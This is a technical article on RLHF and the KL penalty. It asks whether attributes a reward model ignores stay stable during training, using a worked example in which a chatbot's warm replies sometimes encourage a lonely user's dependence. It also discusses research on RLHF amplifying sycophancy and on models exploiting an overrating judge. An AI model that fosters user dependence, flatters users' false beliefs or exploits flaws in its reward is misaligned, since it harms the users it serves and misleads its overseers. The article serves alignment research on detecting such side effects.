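# Does a KL penalty preserve the attributes a reward model ignores?

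## The KL penalty and attributes a reward model ignores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses people prefer. Developers collect human comparisons between responses and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that scores any response. They then train the language model to write high-scoring responses. In most versions, they also penalize it for moving away from the reference model, a fixed copy of the language model from the start of this training. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the penalty as the most popular way of restraining such training as of 2026, though he notes in *Lecture 10* that some recent recipes for tool-using models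 leave it out.

A reward model doesn't score every attribute of a response. Suppose a company rewards its chatbot for warmth. Some warm replies to a lonely user also encourage dependence, for instance by suggesting that the chatbot is better company than the user's friends, but the reward model neither rewards nor penalizes this. Does training make the chatbot encourage dependence more often? One argument is that the KL penalty keeps this behaviour as frequent as it was before training. Another is that the behaviour becomes more frequent anyway, because it accompanies warmth. This invented example is simple enough to make both arguments exact.

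### From comparisons to a score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give a clear early account of the procedure. They took posts from the website Reddit, gathered several summaries of each, showed people two at a time and asked which was better. This gave them more than 64,000 comparisons. For the reward model they took a language model that could already summarise and added a final layer that outputs a single number. If $y_w$ is the summary a person preferred for post $x$, and $y_l$ the one that person rejected, training lowers the loss

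$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a predicted probability that a person prefers the first summary. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The loss is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the summary the person chose. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so if a property adds the same amount to both, the comparison provides no information about that amount.

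The team then trained the summariser itself, or policy. It writes a summary, the reward model scores the whole text, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the summariser's weights to make high-scoring summaries more likely. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from examples.

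### The objective, and what KL divergence measures

With the penalty included, training tries to find the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average score of the trained model's responses. In the second term, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient, so a larger $\beta$ holds the trained model closer to the reference. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) writes the coefficient as $1/\gamma$, and some papers write it as $1/\beta$, so that a larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty.

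The divergence itself is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Take only two outcomes, a warm response and a cool one. The reference model writes a warm response 50% of the time and the trained model 80% of the time. Then the divergence is $0.8\log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2\log(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 - 0.183$, or about 0.19 nats. If both models wrote warm responses half the time it would be zero.

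If warm responses now earn one point and cool ones none, going from 50% to 80% warm raises the average reward by 0.3. With $\beta = 1$ the penalty is 0.19, so the move is worthwhile. With $\beta = 2$ the penalty is 0.39, so staying at 50% or making a smaller move is better. The penalty also depends on the reference model's starting probability. Raising an outcome from 1% to 50% adds about 1.6 nats of KL, far more than the step from 50% to 80%, so making rare behaviour common incurs a large penalty.

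Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so the training code samples responses from the trained model and averages the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward usually comes once, at the end of the response, while the penalty builds up with each token (a word or a fragment of one). The total divergence can be large. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction. They adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, on continuations only 24 tokens long.

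### What "ignoring" an attribute can mean

A reward model ignores an attribute if changing the attribute, while holding constant everything the model does score, leaves the score unchanged. This is a property of the fitted function, and it's easy to confuse with facts about the people who made the comparisons or the company that commissioned them. People describe three situations as ignoring, and the description is much more likely to be accurate in some than in others.

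The safest case is one where the compared responses differed in the attribute and the raters didn't care. If some of the paired replies encouraged dependence and others didn't, and this had no effect on which reply people chose, then scoring replies differently for dependence would make the reward model's predictions worse, so the loss pushes that difference towards zero. With enough such comparisons, the score doesn't depend on the attribute, provided the attribute doesn't always appear together with something the raters did care about.

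The effect is less clear when the compared responses never differed in the attribute. *What's In My Human Feedback* (2025) separates the two cases by first identifying which differences a preference dataset contains, its "measurable preferences", and then which of those predict the raters' choices. If no reply in the data encouraged dependence, the loss doesn't directly constrain how the reward model scores a reply that does. The score then depends on what the reward model retained from its earlier training as a language model.

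There is good evidence that a reward model inherits preferences from its pretrained base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on two open families, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In one pair that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest and the Llama-based model variations of "Freedom". They found the same leaning in the log-probabilities of the underlying language models, and it persisted when they trained new reward models themselves on identical data. One-word answers are very different from conversation, so the size of the effect on ordinary responses is uncertain.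 Still, the absence of an attribute from the preference data is a poor reason to assume that the reward model scores it neutrally.

In the remaining case, designers think the reward model ignores an attribute, but it scores the attribute as a stand-in for something else. For example, if raters favour careful answers and careful answers tend to have headings, the reward model may learn to reward headings. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), preference models favoured structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time, and the paper linked these preferences to patterns in the training data. Further training on counterfactual examples reduced the average skew by only about a tenth. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) offers a way to look for such cases before training, by sorting the data into topics and checking whether the labels favour a trait everywhere or only where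 it makes sense.

In a test of the KL penalty, a trait may change because the reward model gave higher scores for it without anyone noticing. That change is an ordinary effect of the reward, so it is not evidence for or against the claim that the penalty preserves attributes the reward model ignores.

### Why developers added the penalty

Researchers first justified the KL penalty mainly as a way to keep the text readable and the reward model's scores trustworthy. Without a penalty, a model maximizes its reward by writing the single highest-scoring response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. Ziegler and colleagues published samples from a run with no penalty, which consist of strings of exclamation marks and repeated words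 such as "easily easily easily". Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty deters collapse and also keeps the model from writing summaries so unlike the reward model's training data that the scores would mean little.

Researchers have also long hoped the KL penalty would protect attributes the reward ignores. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network to write melodies, rewarding it for following hand-written rules of music theory and penalizing it for leaving the distribution it had learned from real music. They knew the rules were incomplete and wanted the data to supply the rest. Ziegler and colleagues used the same idea more narrowly in their fiction task, where they asked raters to judge style alone and relied on the KL term to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

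The KL penalty's success at preventing gibberish is limited evidence that it preserves every attribute the reward model ignores. Gibberish is nearly impossible under the reference model. A token with a 1 in 10,000 chance under the reference model adds about 9 nats to the KL divergence if the trained model writes it with near certainty. A warm reply that also encourages dependence is ordinary text, and the reference model already writes some. Making such replies somewhat more common adds little to the divergence, so a penalty that easily prevents gibberish may do little to prevent this change.

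Better evidence for the broad claim comes from research on forgetting. Lambert reports work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who fine-tuned models on new tasks and measured how much worse they became at old ones. The decline closely tracked the KL divergence between the original and trained models ($R^2$ = 0.96), even though they measured the divergence on the new task's prompts. Models that stay close to the original do seem to keep abilities that nobody was rewarding. It is unclear whether the same holds for a tendency such as encouraging dependence, which could grow a good deal without lowering a test score.

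### The two arguments

The anchoring argument starts from two warm replies that get the same score from the reward model, though one of them encourages dependence. Moving their relative probabilities away from those under the reference model increases the KL divergence without increasing the reward. Suppose 20% of the reference model's warm replies encourage dependence and training raises this to 40%. That change adds about 0.10 nats of KL divergence among warm replies, with no gain in reward. A model that maximises the objective would therefore keep the share at 20%. The same reasoning applies among cool replies, and to any other attribute that the reward model truly ignores. In the exact optimum, replies with equal reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model.

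According to the entanglement argument, a developer who rewards warmth also gets more of whatever accompanies it. The reference model learned from human writing, where traits don't appear separately. People who write affectionately may also be people who write "you can always come to me", and the model may have learned the two as a package. On this view, a flat score for dependence doesn't keep it from changing, because rewarding warmth also affects dependence indirectly, and a KL penalty only limits the size of that effect.

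The word "accompanies" can refer to two different relationships. One is correlation in the reference model. Suppose 20% of the reference model's warm replies encourage dependence, but only 5% of its cool ones do. If half of all replies are warm, 12.5% of all replies encourage dependence. If training then raises the warm share to 80% and changes nothing else, the overall rate rises to 17%, while the rates among warm and cool replies stay at 20% and 5%.

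This can happen even with perfect KL-regularised training, and the penalty helps to cause it. To hold the overall rate at 12.5% with 80% of replies warm, the model would have to encourage dependence less often within at least one of the two groups, which would increase the KL penalty without earning any reward. So the anchoring argument implies that the conditional rates stay fixed, but not that the overall rate, which is what users experience, stays fixed.

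Shared parameters also tie attributes together. A language model's behaviour comes from one large set of weights, so a change that makes replies warmer may also make the warm ones more likely to encourage dependence, raising the conditional rate above 20%. Here the anchoring argument does apply, because the rise increases the KL divergence and the penalty pushes against it. But how well the penalty works depends on how close training gets to the exact optimum. Korbak and colleagues note that a model with a given architecture may be unable to represent that optimum. Training may also stop early. In a test where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimal reward, their trained models fell well short of it after two million samples, the number used in their main experiments, and longer training closed most of the gap.

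Their summarisation results show how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. With KL penalties in place ($\beta$ of 0.03 for Reddit posts and 0.1 for news articles), the share of summaries that opened by copying the first three words of the source rose from 1.3% to 28.3% on Reddit and from 10.4% to 77.6% on news. The instructions asked raters for accuracy and did not mention copying. The paper suggests that the original model was accurate when it copied, so rewarding accuracy reinforced copying. In that case, copying increased because it was correlated with accuracy in the reference model. But the raters also preferred the first three sentences of an article, copied unchanged, to the human-written summary 89% of the time, and the paper suspects that some raters checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) says more directly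 that the models learned to copy because the raters preferred copied sentences. If that is right, the reward model was rewarding copying directly. Testing this would require comparing its scores for copied and reworded summaries of equal accuracy.

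## Worked example: the exact optimum when only warmth is rewarded

Suppose 40% of the reference model's responses are warm, and that 10% of the warm responses and 2% of the others encourage dependence. The overall rate of dependence is then 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%. The reward model gives every warm response 1 point and every other response 0, whether or not the response encourages dependence. The KL coefficient β is 0.5. With these numbers, we can calculate exactly how often the model that maximises the training objective encourages dependence.

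### The optimum

Imagine adding a little probability to one response $y$. Per unit of probability, the average reward rises by $r(x,y)$ and the KL divergence rises by $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + 1$. At the best possible model, moving probability from one response to another can't bring any improvement, so $r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ must have the same value for every response. Solving for $\pi$ gives

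$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

Each response's optimal probability is its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by the total of these products so that the probabilities sum to one. Zhao (2026) gives the full proof in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning.

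Here the weight is $e^{1/0.5} = e^2 \approx 7.39$ for a warm response and $e^0 = 1$ for any other.

| Kind of response | Reference | Weight | Product | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, encourages dependence | 4.0% | 7.39 | 0.296 | 8.31% |
| Warm, does not | 36.0% | 7.39 | 2.660 | 74.81% |
| Other, encourages dependence | 1.2% | 1 | 0.012 | 0.34% |
| Other, does not | 58.8% | 1 | 0.588 | 16.54% |
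| Total | 100% | | 3.556 | 100% |

The share of warm responses rises from 40% to 83%. Dependence rises from 5.2% to 8.65% overall, although it isn't rewarded. But its rate is still 10% among warm responses (8.31 / 83.13) and 2% among the others. The KL divergence from the reference is 0.39 nats.

To check that no other model does better, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses an identity that holds for every model $\pi$:

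$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The left side is the training objective. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the objective reaches its maximum, $\beta \log Z$, only at $\pi^*$. In the example, the maximum is 0.63. The reference model scores 0.40. A model that writes only warm responses, with dependence still at 10%, scores 0.54 because its KL penalty is larger than that of $\pi^*$.

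The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as a stand-in for the likelihood. The prior odds that a response is warm are 40 to 60, and the reward multiplies them by 7.39, giving odds of 4.9 to 1, or a probability of 83%. Evidence about warmth alone changes the probability of dependence only to the extent that the two were already correlated in the reference model.

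A developer might instead fix a target average reward, say 0.83, and look for the model that reaches it with the least KL. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) shows that the solution has the same exponential form. The conclusions below therefore don't depend on whether the developer sets the weight of the KL penalty or a required level of reward.

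### Why the rate among warm responses stays at 10%

The table gives the result for one attribute. The general reason is the chain rule for KL divergence, which splits the divergence into parts. Let $w$ record whether a response is warm and let $s$ stand for everything else about it: its length, its jokes, whether it encourages dependence. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(w) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(w)\big) + \sum_w \pi(w)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(s \mid w) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid w)\big).$$

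The first term on the right measures how much the frequency of warm responses has changed. The sum measures how much the mix of responses has changed within the warm group and within the other group. The reward depends only on $w$, so changing the mix within a group can't raise the reward, but it makes the sum positive and lowers the objective. The sum is therefore zero at the optimum, so $\pi^*(s \mid w) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid w)$.

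This is the exact form of the anchoring argument. Among responses with the same reward, all other attributes have the same distribution as in the reference model. In the example, all 0.39 nats of KL divergence come from the change in warmth. Also doubling the rate of dependence among warm responses, to 20%, would add 0.037 nats and lower the objective by 0.018 points.

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, state the same result for pairs: two responses with equal reward keep their relative probabilities. They contrast this with self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has a correct answer in its prompt. The copy assigns more probability to responses that resemble that answer, so self-distillation doesn't preserve the relative probabilities of equally correct responses.

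One experiment compared reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to self-distillation on a toy problem with 100 possible actions, half of them rewarded, in two separate regions. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty kept both rewarded regions at every positive coefficient tested. Self-distillation collapsed onto the region that the starting model slightly favoured, and no coefficient prevented this. So a KL penalty preserves conditional rates only if the training signal also does not vary with the attribute in question.

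Any method that multiplies reference probabilities by a function of the reward alone, exponential or not, leaves the mix of responses at each reward level unchanged. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* also solves the objective with the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction, from the reference to the trained model. Its solution divides the reference probability by a term that depends on the reward. In the example, with β = 0.5, 76% of responses are warm, and 10% of those still encourage dependence.

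Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score, works the same way if it breaks ties at random. With N = 4, the chosen response is warm if at least one of the four draws is warm, so 87% of chosen responses are warm, and again 10% of the warm ones encourage dependence.

*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization* argues from the same formula that a model can satisfy the RLHF objective by concentrating on a narrow subset of high-reward responses, and that RLHF therefore often converges to a policy with little diversity. The exact optimum does lose variety when it drops low-reward responses. But narrowing the range of responses with equal reward raises the KL without raising the reward, so the optimum doesn't do this. If a trained model has narrowed in that way, either the reward model scored those responses differently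 or training didn't reach the optimum.

### What happens to the overall rate

If dependence appeared in 5.2% of the reference model's warm responses and 5.2% of its other responses, the overall rate would stay at 5.2% for every value of β, even when training made the model much warmer. Under the exact optimum, the rate of an unscored attribute changes only if the attribute is correlated with reward in the reference model.

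Because warmth and dependence are correlated in the example, lowering β changes the overall rate of dependence. Warm responses become more common, but their rate of dependence stays at 10%, so the overall rate approaches 10% and does not pass it.

| β | Warm | Dependence among warm | Dependence overall | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.4% | 10% | 6.19% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 64.4% | 10% | 7.16% | 0.12 |
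| 0.5 | 83.1% | 10% | 8.65% | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 97.3% | 10% | 9.79% | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 10% | just under 10% | 0.92 |

The overall rate can't exceed 10%, however small β is. In general, the ceiling is the attribute's rate among the reference model's highest-reward responses, because the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to those responses as β shrinks. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) similarly notes that, for tasks with a pass or fail score, the target at small β is roughly proportional to the reference model on the set of successful answers.

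As β falls, warm responses, and any attributes that occur only in them, become at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as frequent, so a phrase that the reference model produces once in a million responses will appear at most 2.5 times in a million. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, but Zhao points out that language models rarely assign exactly zero to any text.

Removing the penalty entirely is different from making it very small. With β at exactly zero, every model that writes only warm responses earns the maximum reward of 1, whether it encourages dependence in none of its responses, 10% of them, or all of them. How often the trained model encourages dependence therefore depends on the details of training.

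*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves results about two common algorithms, REINFORCE and GRPO, in a simplified version of this situation, where the model chooses among several options that each earn 1 point and one that earns nothing. Without a KL penalty, and with small enough training steps, the probability almost surely ends up entirely on one of the rewarded options, because a rewarded option gains probability when it is sampled, which makes it more likely to be sampled again. With a penalty, if REINFORCE converges, the rewarded options end up with the same relative probabilities they had at the start.

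If we treat warm responses with and without dependence as two equally rewarded options, training without a penalty would push the rate of dependence among warm responses from 10% to either 0% or 100%. The update favours options that are already common, so 0% is more likely, but the reward doesn't guarantee it. Real training rarely runs long enough for a complete collapse. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that models trained without an explicit penalty usually stay fairly close to their starting point because training stops early. The rate of a particular attribute can still change in a model that stays close overall.

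### Predicting the shift from a covariance

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula for the change in any attribute under the exact optimum. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 otherwise. For a given prompt, and with β in the convention used here,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big).$$

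The covariance is positive when responses with the attribute tend to have larger weights than responses without it. The right side depends only on the reference model and the reward, so in principle a developer can compute the shift before training.

For a yes-or-no attribute, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average weight between responses with and without it, where $p$ is the attribute's rate in the reference. In the example, 77% of the responses that encourage dependence are warm, so their average weight is 5.91. Only 38% of the remaining responses are warm, and their average weight is 3.43. With $p = 0.052$, the covariance is 0.0493 × 2.49. Dividing by the overall average weight, 3.556, gives a rise of 3.45 percentage points, as in the table. Because $p(1-p)$ is small for a rare attribute, its rate changes by only a few points when β is large. When β is small, even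 a rare attribute can become common, provided that few responses without it earn as much reward.

When β is large compared with the differences in reward, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the formula reduces to a simple rule:

$$\text{change in rate} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(g, r)}{\beta}.$$

The covariance is the share of responses that are both warm and encourage dependence, minus the product of the two separate shares: 0.04 − 0.4 × 0.052 = 0.0192. Dividing by β = 0.5 gives a predicted rise of 3.8 points in the share that encourage dependence, compared with an exact rise of 3.45. At β = 2 the prediction is closer, at 0.96 points against 0.99. At β = 0.1 the rule predicts 19.2 points, but the largest possible rise is 4.8. The rule is accurate only while warmth rises roughly in proportion to 1/β, which stops once nearly every response is warm.

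The rule can even get the direction wrong when the reward has more than two levels. Shapira and colleagues note that as optimisation gets stronger, a few responses with extremely high reward can dominate the average weight. For example, suppose responses that encourage dependence get a reward of 0 90% of the time and 3 the other 10%, while all other responses get 0.5. The dependence-encouraging responses have the lower average reward, 0.3 against 0.5, so weak training makes them rarer. But at β = 0.5 their average weight is about 41, against 2.7 for the other responses, so they become much more common. With only two reward levels, as in the warmth example, the direction is the same for every β.

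The analysis above describes an optimum that training may not reach, especially when the two traits share parameters. Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the reward gap predicts drift in practice, using agreement with users' false beliefs as the attribute.

### The conditional-rate test

The exact optimum suggests a way to tell the two kinds of tie apart, which is to compare how often an attribute occurs among responses with the rewarded trait before and after training. If the attribute's overall rate has risen but this conditional rate hasn't, correlation in the reference model is enough to explain the rise. If the conditional rate has changed, something else contributed, probably shared parameters or a reward model that scored the attribute after all. In the example, the overall rate rises from 5.2% to 8.65% while the rate among warm responses stays at 10%, which suggests the rise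 came from correlation in the reference model.

The comparison has to be between responses with the same reward, and responses labelled "warm" may differ in reward. Suppose the reward model gives half a point to mildly warm responses and a full point to very warm ones. In the reference model, 30% of responses are mildly warm, and 5% of those encourage dependence. Another 10% are very warm, and 25% of those encourage dependence. Together these groups still make up 40% of responses, with a 10% rate of dependence. At β = 0.5 the exact optimum keeps the rates at 5% and 25%, but very warm responses make up a larger share of warm responses, so the overall rate among warm responses rises to 14.5%. Someone who sorted responses only into warm and not warm would wrongly attribute this increase to shared parameters. In this version, the rate at the exact optimum cannot exceed 25%, the rate among very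 warm responses.

Pooling different prompts can mislead in the same way, since the optimum applies to each prompt separately. Suppose half the prompts are chat about hobbies, where the reference model answers warmly 70% of the time and 8% of its warm replies encourage dependence. The other half are worries about health, where 10% of replies are warm and 24% of those encourage dependence. Overall, 40% of replies are again warm, and 10% of the warm ones encourage dependence. After training at β = 0.5, the share of warm replies more than quadruples for health prompts but rises much less for hobby prompts, where it was already high. The pooled rate of encouraging dependence among warm replies therefore rises to 13.2%, even though the rates within each group stay at 8% and 24%. To avoid this, a test should compare responses to the same prompts, within narrow bands of the reward model's score.

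If the rate of dependence among warm responses changes, the two possible causes are hidden scoring and shared parameters. Hidden scoring is easier to check. If the reward model gives responses that encourage dependence an extra $\delta$ points, the exact optimum multiplies the odds that a warm response encourages dependence by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. At β = 0.5, an unnoticed bonus of 0.2 points raises the rate from 10% to 14.2%. Conversely, a researcher who observes that rise can calculate that hidden scoring would require a bonus of about 0.2 points, and can look for it by scoring pairs of responses that differ only in whether they encourage dependence. If the reward model scores both responses alike, shared parameters become the more likely cause.

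That check has to cover the kinds of responses the trained model writes. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses an automated judge that is right about ordinary responses but overrates a rare bad kind. Suppose the reference model writes the bad kind 1% of the time, and the judge gives those responses 1 point and all others 0. The judge makes no error on 99 of every 100 samples from the reference model, yet at β = 0.1 the optimal model writes bad responses 99.6% of the time. In the paper's experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting the judge with expert labels on ordinary samples did not fix the problem, but correcting it on samples chosen to cover what the optimised model might write reduced the problem.

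Researchers can also estimate the exact optimum without training anything. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) draws 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference model, weights each by its exponentiated reward, and averages over the weighted pool. The same calculation would give the rate of dependence at the optimum, both overall and among warm responses, which could be compared with the trained model's rates. It works best when the KL is modest, because a pool of 8,192 equally likely samples can't represent a divergence above log 8,192, or about 9 nats. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats for positive sentiment.

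Telling a conditional rate of 14% from one of 10% takes about 1,000 warm responses from each model, at a 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many evaluations report only the overall rate, which isn't enough to run the test. The ceiling still allows a partial check if the reference model's rate among its highest-reward responses is known. In the original example, an overall rate of 9% after training would be compatible with correlation alone, but 15% would not, because the exact optimum allows at most 10% at any β.

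## The same example when the two traits share parameters

The exact optimum assumes that training can set the probability of every response separately. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) makes this assumption explicit by defining the best policy over all possible distributions of responses to each prompt. Training can't do this for a language model, because most of the model's weights affect its answers to nearly every prompt. Shared parameters can therefore raise the rate of dependence among warm replies above 10%.

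Restrictions of this kind can greatly change the result of training. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. In the example, the model can only move within a restricted family, and DPO lowers the true reward even with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. According to the paper, RLHF with an accurate reward model would have raised the reward in any family, but that guarantee doesn't cover attributes the reward doesn't score.

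### How one update spreads

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, ask what happens to a network's prediction on one input $x_o$ after a single training step on a different example, $x_u$ with the correct answer $y_u$. For a small learning rate $\eta$, they show that

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; A(x_o)\; K(x_o, x_u)\; G(x_u, y_u).$$

$G$ is the gap between the network's current prediction on the training example and the target, so it sets the size and direction of the push. $A$ depends only on the network's current probabilities for $x_o$. $K$ causes the spreading. It compares the network's gradients at the two inputs, and is large when the weight changes that affect the output for $x_u$ also affect the output for $x_o$, and near zero when they don't.

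A small network that reads handwritten digits illustrates this. Training it on an image of a 4 raises the probability of the answer "4" for other 4s, but also for some 9s, because the network represents the two digits similarly. Over many steps, the network develops a lasting tendency to confuse them. In language models, training on one response also slightly raises the probability of similar responses to the same prompt. The analysis assumes that the relative influence between examples stays fairly stable during training, which was checked on the digit network and on language models.

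Reinforcement learning also changes the model through gradients of log-probabilities, weighted by reward, so the same term matters there. If a rewarded reply such as "I'm so glad you told me" shares features with "you can always come to me", raising the probability of the first also raises the probability of the second. The developer wanted the first effect, but the second depends on how the pretrained model happens to represent the two replies.

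### One parameter for two traits

In this version of the worked example, β is 0.5 and training can change only one number, θ. The model adds θ to the log-odds of warmth and θ/2 to the log-odds of dependence, whether or not the reply is warm. At θ = 0 the model is the reference model.

Adding θ to the log-odds multiplies the odds by $e^\theta$. At θ = 1, for example, the odds of warmth go from 0.67 to 1.81, so its probability rises from 40% to 64%. The odds of dependence among warm replies go from 0.111 to 0.183, a rise from 10% to 15.5%. As θ increases, the model earns more reward for warmth and pays a larger KL penalty for both changes. The objective is highest at θ ≈ 1.65:

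| | Reference | Exact optimum | Best θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm replies | 40% | 83% | 78% |
| Dependence among warm replies | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Dependence among other replies | 2% | 2% | 4.4% |
| Dependence overall | 5.2% | 8.65% | 16.7% |
| KL (nats) | 0 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Objective | 0.40 | 0.634 | 0.610 |

Dependence has more than tripled overall and doubled among warm replies, and the objective is only 0.024 points below its maximum. The rise exceeds the 10% ceiling that holds for every exact optimum in this example, so the conditional-rate test would detect it. For hidden scoring to explain the same doubling, the reward model would have to give dependence a bonus of about 0.41 points.

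The total KL is lower than at the exact optimum because each increase in warmth now also changes dependence, which adds to the KL penalty, so training stops at 78% warm instead of 83%. By the chain rule, 0.29 of the 0.33 nats come from the change in warmth and only 0.04 from the change in dependence. A developer who watched the total KL would see a smaller number for the model with the larger side effect. A low KL therefore doesn't show that unscored attributes stayed the same, and the developer has to measure them to find out.

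Lowering β makes the difference from the exact optimum larger:

| β | Warm (one θ) | Dependence among warm (one θ) | Dependence overall (one θ) | Dependence overall (exact optimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 12% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 62% | 15% | 10.4% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 16.7% | 8.65% |
| 0.25 | 90% | 29% | 26% | 9.8% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 41% | 40% | just under 10% |

With one shared parameter, θ grows without limit as β shrinks, and the share of replies that are both warm and dependence-encouraging approaches 100%. At β = 0.1 the total KL is about 1.1 nats, higher than the 0.92 at the exact optimum, so it can fall on either side of the optimum's KL.

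A larger β still keeps dependence closer to its starting level, but only by limiting the change in warmth too, because the model cannot change one trait without changing the other.

The factor of one half and its sign are assumptions. If θ lowered the log-odds of dependence by θ/2 instead, the best θ would be about 1.9, and dependence among warm replies would fall to about 4%. The overall rate would fall to 3.5%, even though warmth and dependence are positively correlated in the reference model. So shared parameters can raise or lower the rate of an unscored attribute, and the correlation in the reference model doesn't determine which.

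### Why training might not undo the side effect

Real language models have billions of weights, so one shared parameter is an extreme case. If the model also had a second parameter that changed only the log-odds of dependence, training could raise warmth with the first and cancel the side effect with the second, and the best setting would again be the exact optimum. How close training gets to that optimum depends on whether the weights contain such a direction and whether the penalty pushes hard enough along it before training ends.

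The KL divergence is smallest at the reference model, so the penalty has no gradient at the first step. The weights initially move only in the direction that raises reward, along with any other changes that direction causes, and the penalty begins to act once the model has drifted. In the example, at θ = 1.65, the objective rises by 0.056 per unit of the second parameter if it moves to reduce dependence, compared with 0.24 per unit of θ at the start of training. The correction is therefore less than a quarter as strong as the initial push towards warmth, and in real training it also has to compete with sampling noise. With enough steps it would still prevail in this two-parameter model, but Ziegler and colleagues' runs stopped well short of their estimated optimum, so real training may not take enough steps.

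*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for an alternative route in a related setting, supervised fine-tuning with no reward model. Training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on risky financial advice also made its answers to unrelated questions worse. The researchers repeated the training with many learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the financial advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. None did by a meaningful margin. On the larger question sets, the biggest advantage of a run with lower training loss was about 2 to 4 points out of 100. This fits the idea that gradient training keeps finding the solution that the pretrained representations make easiest to reach. But the experiment covers only one model and one dataset, and changing the learning-rate schedule is a weak way to steer training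 towards a different solution.

### Prompts outside the training set

The training objective averages the reward and the KL divergence only over the training prompts. If these are all chats about hobbies, the model's replies to people with health worries can change without increasing the KL penalty.

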